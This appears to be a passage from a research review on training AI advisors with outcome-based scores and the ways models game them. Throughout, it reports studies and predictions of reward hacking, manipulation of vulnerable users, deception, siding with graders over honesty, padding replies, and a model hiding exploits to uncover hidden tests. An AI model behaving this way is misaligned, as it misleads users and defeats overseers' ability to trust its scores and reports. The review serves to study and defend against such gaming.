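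Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, give advice in the middle of a task. In their October 2026 study, an agent works on a question that requires several searches, and the training procedure stops it at a random step. The advisor writes 16 alternative pieces of advice. The agent continues from exactly the same point with each one, and each earns 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training reinforces advice in proportion to its advantage:

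Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Rᵢ is the result for one piece of advice, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the results for all 16. If four of the 16 lead to success, each of those four has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other 12 has an advantage of −0.58.

Judging advice by its results is a problem because a single run can succeed by luck. The researchers tried averaging five runs for each piece of advice, but final performance was similar to using one run. The luck seems to even out over thousands of comparisons.

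Here, each piece of advice is compared with the average of the others. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried comparing each piece with no advice, which worked well early on but later fell behind in the one run they plotted. They suggest that once most advice is better than no advice, even the weaker pieces earn a reward. A no-advice baseline may therefore be better for judging a finished model than for training one.

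When the agent searched a supplied set of passages, the trained advisor raised its success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%. The same small model without the training raised it only to 23.3%, and Kimi K3, a much stronger model, raised it to 29.1%. The trained advisor also helped three other agents it had never worked with, raising their success rates on the supplied passages by 9 to 13 percentage points. When these agents searched Wikipedia, a separately trained advisor raised their success rates by only 1 to 6 points.

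### Advice that suits one agent can distract another

On a web research task, the smaller of two agents tended to stop before it had enough evidence, and benefited most when the advisor suggested a specific search. The larger one tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and benefited most from being told to stop and answer. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the agents chose when to ask for advice. In one test of timing, giving advice at the fourth step instead of the third raised the success rate from 17.8% to 30.9%.

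*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) found a similar difference between agents in how specific advice should be. Telling a small shopping agent to "inspect all option buttons" did not help, but instructions such as "click the size button labelled 'xx-large'" raised its score by almost nine points on a 100-point scale. A stronger agent for financial research gained mainly from general advice, such as covering every company named in the question.

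Koyluoglu's method runs an agent on each training question with several strategies, including its usual one, and grades the results. A teacher model that can see the grades and the correct answers chooses the advice that would have helped, and a small advisor learns to predict that advice from the question alone. With the advisor, the financial agent met 56.6% of the grading criteria, up from 52.9%, in a single run of 220 questions. The criteria are a rubric for the agent's written answers, so the outcome measured is still a grade on text rather than anyone's profit.

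A teacher that has seen the outcome may put the answer into the advice. Koyluoglu limits this by making the teacher choose from a fixed list of general instructions. *AdviSD* (2026), which also trains an advisor on reviews written after the task, tells its teacher not to include facts that the advisor couldn't have known at the time. Both methods also teach the advisor when to hold back. In two of Koyluoglu's four settings, including the shopping one, the advisor learns to recommend no change when no strategy beats the agent's usual one.

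### Advisors that do the work themselves

Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on mathematics problems. After a few hundred training steps, the advisor increasingly wrote out complete solutions for the agent to copy. This is the best possible strategy under the reward, because a correct solution succeeds every time if the agent always copies it, while a hint leaves room for error. The researchers see this as a limitation because the advisor has learned to solve problems instead of giving guidance that works elsewhere.

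People sometimes need a complete answer, as when they have chest pain. But a user who copies an answer may be no better prepared next time, and can't easily tell whether the answer is wrong. A developer who wants the model to teach has to count the user's later decisions in the reward, including some made without the model.

### From agents to people

Some of these methods should carry over to human followers. Feedback should come after the outcome, from someone who knows about the alternatives as well as the chosen option. The reward should not penalize a model for leaving a good plan alone, because advice takes people's time and can make a decision worse. Developers should also train models with several kinds of follower. Some patients play down their symptoms and need a push, like the agent that stops searching too soon. Others worry too much and need a reason to stop, but a model trained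 on one average patient may push both groups.

An agent can return to the same point and try 16 pieces of advice, but a person would remember the earlier advice. A developer could instead give different replies to similar people, but would need a great many of them. Polezhaev and colleagues trained their search advisors for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 128, which implies roughly 256,000 agent runs or more for each advisor. The Oxford trial, by comparison, collected 1,800 responses from people using a model.

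The early stages of training would also be dangerous. In the experiment by Asawa and colleagues, an untrained advisor led to some wrong tax calculations on a benchmark, but the same experiment with patients could kill someone. An agent's task also has a fixed goal and usually a quick result, while people have different goals, which the advice can change, and they may not know for years whether a decision was right.

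Training on human outcomes will therefore rely mostly on simulated followers, which models can learn to exploit. Liang et al. and Band et al. both trained in simulation and then tested the finished model on real people, which is the most sensible approach so far. For medical or financial advice, developers would need to repeat the human test as training continues, because a simulator that predicts people's reactions to a model's original replies may fail on the new kinds of reply that training produces.

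## How models can game the mapping, and what limits it

Training a model on a follower score rewards any text that the extractor turns into a valuable action. The model can learn to give better advice, as its developer hopes, but it can also learn to game the mapping. It does this when it exploits how text becomes actions to raise its score without improving its advice.

A score can be accurate enough to compare models and still fail in training. Suppose a phrase makes the extractor overrate a reply by 10 units, but only one reply in a thousand contains it. The phrase adds 0.01 units to the model's average score, which no evaluator would notice. Training on the score makes high-scoring text more common, and if the phrase spreads to every reply, the average will be 10 units too high.

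Picking the highest-scoring reply has a similar effect. Suppose the true quality of replies has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the extractor adds random errors of the same size. If a developer generates 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, it will score about 2.5 units above average, but only half of that comes from better advice and the rest from random errors in its favour. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this as a general problem with optimising against a learned model of reality, because the optimal policy will exploit the model's inaccuracies.

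### A wide range that scores like a precise one

Under the midpoint rule used by Choukhmane and colleagues, for example, "save 0–45% of your income" counts as saving 22.5%, the same as "save 22.5%". Suppose 22.5% is right for this user, and each percentage point above or below it lowers the score by 1. Saving nothing, the do-nothing baseline, then scores −22.5.

Real readers would probably react to the two replies differently. Suppose that after the precise reply, 60% of readers save 22.5%, 30% save 10% and 10% save nothing. After the wide one, 20% of readers save 22.5%, 30% save 10%, 40% save nothing and 10% save 45%.

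| Score against the do-nothing baseline | "Save 22.5%" | "Save 0–45%" |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor that takes the midpoint | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Extractor that spreads readers evenly over the range | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| Invented real readers | 16.5 | 7.5 |

The midpoint rule overrates the precise reply by 6 units and the wide one by 15. Spreading readers evenly over the range still overrates both but ranks them correctly.

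As long as the two replies get the same follower score, that score doesn't push a model toward the wide range. But if the developer also rewards high user ratings, training will favor the wide range, because users can follow "0–45%" without changing what they already do. A sign of this is that ranges widen during training while their midpoints stay the same. Banning ranges would go too far, since a narrower range such as 15–30% has the same midpoint and can be sensible advice.

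### Routes that nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on a follower score and then checked whether it learned to game the step from text to action, so the four routes below are predictions based on how extractors and scores work.

A model could write one message for the reader and another for the extractor. Because the financial study's rules give priority to annual dollar amounts, a reply could tell the user for four paragraphs to relax and enjoy their money, then end with "Summary: save $9,000 this year". The extractor would record $9,000, while many readers would remember only the reassurance. To check for this, an evaluator can delete the last line and score the reply again. If the score drops sharply but readers' choices barely change, the line mainly influenced the extractor. In medicine, a rule that records the strongest referral anywhere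 in a reply would reward a model for ending every answer with "or go to the emergency department".

A model could also list every plausible action so that none counts as omitted. Wu and colleagues' strict reading of implied actions would encourage this. Suppose a reply lists 12 actions, one of them vital, and the reader picks four at random. The reader will take the vital action only a third of the time, but a literal extractor gives the reply full credit for it. The sign of this padding is that replies contain more and more recommendations while readers act on a smaller share of them. Penalties for harmful extras limit the gain. In a simplified example from Wu and colleagues, the inappropriate actions for a patient with an uncomplicated urinary infection include advanced imaging, opioids and referral to the emergency room.

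A model can game the score by sending every user to a professional if the test contains only serious cases. In the chest-pain example, a model that sends everyone to hospital scores −1 on patients with a 5% risk of a heart attack, the same as a model that judges each case correctly. If 90% of users instead have a risk of only 0.5%, waiting is better for them, so correct judgement scores −0.55 while sending everyone still scores −1. A referral rate that rises as fast for mild cases as for serious ones is a sign of this gaming.

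An evaluator can also check what cautious replies leave out. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omissions from 0 to 4. In one of its harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five replies, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less.

Finally, a model could learn to advise only where the outcome is easy to score. The financial simulation doesn't cover insurance, housing or managing credit, so advice about them adds little or nothing to the score. With a limit of 200 words, training on this score would favor replies that drop those topics and say more about stock funds. Choukhmane and colleagues used keywords to count 27 topics, including insurance and housing, in people's questions and in GPT-5.2's replies. Repeating this count during training could show whether topics that people ask about are disappearing from the replies.

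A computer can check the outcomes of some tasks exactly. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains agents on tasks such as travel booking and compares the final database with the correct one, so no extractor has to interpret what the agents write. Few questions about health or careers can be checked this way, and a developer who trains mainly on tasks that can be will get a model that is best at those tasks.

### Pressing the user to comply

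If an action is good on average, a model's score rises whenever more people take it, whether they were moved by better reasons or stronger pressure. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on simulated users' approval reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

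Later work rewarded models for writing messages that a simulated audience chose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played 20 different people, who picked the message they preferred. Harmful content such as false claims became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

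The size of the effect varied widely. The share of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% under one training method, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Under the same method, the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. That is about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024, which could easily be chance.

A model can learn from simulated people how to persuade real people. Participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after this kind of training. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, they said the description from the trained version would make them more likely to buy.

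Both experiments rewarded approval or choice, regardless of what happened afterwards. As Liang and colleagues argued, a follower score that uses independent facts to value actions removes the reward for talking people into bad purchases. But it still rewards pressuring users into an action that is good for most of them, including the few for whom it is wrong.

An evaluator can test whether a model relies on pressure by having it argue for a recommendation the evaluator knows is wrong, asking people what they would do, and then immediately telling them the truth. If people accept wrong advice as often as right advice, the model has learned to pressure people rather than give them better reasons.

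### Learning the quirks of a simulated reader

A simulated reader might follow any advice that contains the word "urgent" or cites a statistic. A model trained on that reader would constantly use both. Evaluators can detect this gaming when simulated readers follow the model's advice more often but real people don't.

The best evidence on how much the choice of simulated reader matters comes from Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen 3.6 to write hints that help people tell AI-written Reddit posts from ones written by people. To build the simulated reader, they showed posts and ordinary hints to 2,452 volunteers, who made 21,263 judgements. They then trained five small neural networks to predict those judgements, and rewarded Qwen for hints that the networks predicted would lead people to the right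 answer.

For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with Qwen itself playing the volunteers. They then tested both versions, along with two other training methods, on 693 people:

| Hints | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hints, before training | 51.3% |
| Trained on an AI judge's preferences | 51.0% |
| Trained on Qwen playing the reader | 55.1% |
| Trained on predictions of real people's judgements | 63.7% |

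When Qwen simulated the reader, it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, probably because it could already recognise AI-written text. Hints that worked for Qwen were therefore not necessarily hints that people needed. This doesn't prove that training exploited Qwen's quirks, since a simulated reader that matches people poorly could produce the same gap.

The study is also the best evidence that a follower score can remain valid when a model is trained to raise it, at least on a simple task with two possible answers. But people may have improved without learning to tell machine-written posts from human ones. A hint such as "look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests that a machine wrote the post, while "look for informal emotive language" suggests that a person did. Training rewards Qwen for hints that imply its own verdict, because readers who pick up on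 the tone will score better. Testing the same people later without hints would show whether they had learned anything.

### Models that learn to side with their grader

In most of these examples, a model finds a flaw in the score by trial and error. A model that understands how its grader works could find the flaw directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether training makes models more likely to follow what they believe the grader rewards.

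The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

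| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version breaks the promise | 40% | 24% |
| Late version breaks the promise | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 other coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation mark. This is strong evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show that a finished model with safety training would behave this way, or that the tendency extends to medical or financial advice.

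To adapt the method to advice, a developer could teach one copy of a model that the extractor reads only the first sentence, and another copy that it reads only the last. If the copies move their main recommendation to the sentence they think the extractor reads, the model is writing for the extractor. The documents used to teach this should also say that users prefer the recommendation at the other end, just as the original method's documents gave the grader and the user conflicting preferences. Otherwise, a model might move the recommendation because it assumes users want it there.

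### The nearest test of the mapping

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, although its experiment isn't about advice. A model reads a set of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions, and writes a plan for getting the most out of them. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, converts the plan into actions from a fixed list, which the first model never sees, and calculates the result. In 32 cases based on real regulations, training led the first model to rediscover 61% of the loopholes that regulators or others later moved to close, although nobody had asked it to look for loopholes.

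Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model was exploiting Gemini's interpretation of its plans rather than the rules. People judged 89.8% of a sample of the recorded actions to be reasonable interpretations of the plans. The trained model couldn't reliably guess which of two plans Gemini would score higher. The researchers conclude that the plans target the rules rather than Gemini's preferences.

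That is reassuring but not conclusive, because training can reinforce a phrase that scores well even if the model can't predict that it will. About one label in ten was doubtful. The main runs were short, with 60 plans per set of rules, and a longer run could amplify any errors that consistently favour certain wording. Comparing how often people accept the labels early and late in a long run would be a better test.

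### Whether rubrics fare better

Researchers have studied the gaming of rubrics much more thoroughly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. In one pair of runs, GPT-4o mini decided which rubric criteria each reply met. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the criteria it had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

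The scores GPT-4o mini gave the model kept rising until about the end of training, but the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. About a third of the wrongly credited criteria required several things, and the reply contained only some of them. In another third, the judge credited something the reply only implied or left out.

A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem. The share of wrong credits in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But the replies still seemed to get worse. When the three stronger models used the rubric to compare replies from before and after training, they preferred the later replies for 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the earlier ones for 78.4%.

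On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. The trained model wrote longer replies with more claims, including more false ones, which is similar to listing every action. The evidence comes from small models with one run per setting, and no humans compared the replies, but the results are consistent with how the rubrics were weighted.

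Rubrics don't seem generally safer to train on than follower scores. A follower score based on how real people behave would penalise padding because people stop reading, but one based on a literal extractor would reward padding, as a rubric does. Follower scores also have more parts to exploit, including the extractor, the simulated reader and the values assigned to outcomes. Rubrics are easier to audit because someone can check each credited criterion against the text, though an extractor that quotes its evidence for each action allows a similar check.

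Researchers have yet to test gaming of the mapping directly, but they could adapt a method that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) developed for rubrics in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They deliberately give a judge model a known bias, then observe when the model in training starts to exploit it. For advice, a researcher could make the extractor treat any reply containing the word "today" as urgent, then measure how quickly the word spreads through the model's replies.

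### Using several extractors

Using several extractors makes it harder to exploit one extractor's mistakes, but they can share blind spots. For example, three extractors that all take the midpoint of a range will all read "0–45%" as 22.5%. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger judge, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same.

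Varying the rules may help more. Shan and Shao describe rubric gaming as overfitting to a single version of the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tackles this by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. An extractor could similarly pick the bottom, middle or top of a range at random. "Save 22.5%" would always score 22.5 against the do-nothing baseline, while "save 0–45%" would score 0, 22.5 or 0, an average of 7.5. This makes the reward noisier, so training takes longer, and narrow ranges that express honest uncertainty also score slightly lower.

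A developer can also find and repair defects in the rules before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does for rubrics. Repairs made after the model has found a flaw may come too late. When Liu and colleagues added a rule against each loophole, later plans often kept the same trick, reworded to comply with the rule.

### Followers held out from training

A developer can train a model on some simulated readers and test it on others. *Rubric Dropout* does this with judges. Every 20 training steps, it grades replies to a separate set of questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If only the training judge's scores keep rising, the model is probably gaming that judge, and the developer should stop training or return to an earlier version.

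The held-out reader must not influence any decision about the reward, or the model will gradually adapt to it too. It must also make decisions differently from the training readers. Simulated readers built on different models may all be more attentive than real people, so a reply that buries its main point could pass with all of them.

### Penalties for length and vagueness

Shu and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from the reward for every token (a word or part of a word). Their main reward was 1 plus the logarithm of the predicted chance that a person decides correctly. If that chance is 50%, making a hint 100 tokens longer increases the total reward only if it raises the chance above about 55%. This discourages padding, but it could also lead a model to leave out a warning that matters to only one reader in fifty.

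Penalizing vague words has a similar drawback, because "it depends on your blood pressure" may be the honest answer. Scoring the whole spread of readers' likely actions, as in the savings example, avoids this problem, because vague advice then loses points only if it leads people to worse choices.

Larger penalties may only delay gaming. When Liu and colleagues made their scoring penalties up to 20 times as large, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes.

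### A separate honesty check

Rejecting dishonest replies before scoring them removes some of the reward for deception and pressure. But the honesty checker is another grader that a model can learn to fool, and it may reject good replies. A model also shouldn't check itself. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the trained models flagged only 37% of their own loopholes as exploitative when they reviewed them.

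If the developer uses the check to set the training reward, the model may learn to deceive in ways the check misses. Leaving the check out of training keeps it a better detector but does nothing to discourage lying. One solution is to train with one checker and keep another, preferably with human reviewers, only for testing.

### Hidden cases

Hidden test cases can catch particular ways of gaming the score. Mild cases reveal a model that refers everyone, and questions about insurance or housing reveal a model that has stopped answering questions that don't count toward the score. Experts have to write these cases and replace them regularly, because each use gives developers a chance to tune the model to them.

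Hidden cases are also hard to keep secret from capable models. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Their own examples include models that chose the user over the grader because they recognised the conflict between the two as a test. An advice model should therefore get no feedback on individual hidden cases, and the cases should look like ordinary questions.

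### Regular comparison with real people

Checking predictions against real people's choices is the most reliable defence because it doesn't depend on knowing in advance how a model might game the score. At regular points in training, the developer shows people new replies and compares their choices with what the extractor or simulated reader predicted. A widening gap shows that the score is failing.

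An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of people who choose the right action requires about 390 people for each version of the model. Ten checks would need about 3,900 people, which is practical for written scenarios but not for following patients until their health changes. Small groups, such as the 2% of users who were vulnerable in the study by Williams and Carroll, would need separate samples.

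The developer can learn more from the same budget by testing both a random sample of replies and the replies whose scores rose most during training. The random sample shows how well the score works overall, and the others are the most likely to contain tricks. The developer can then retrain the simulated reader on what people did with both kinds, and test the next version on new people.
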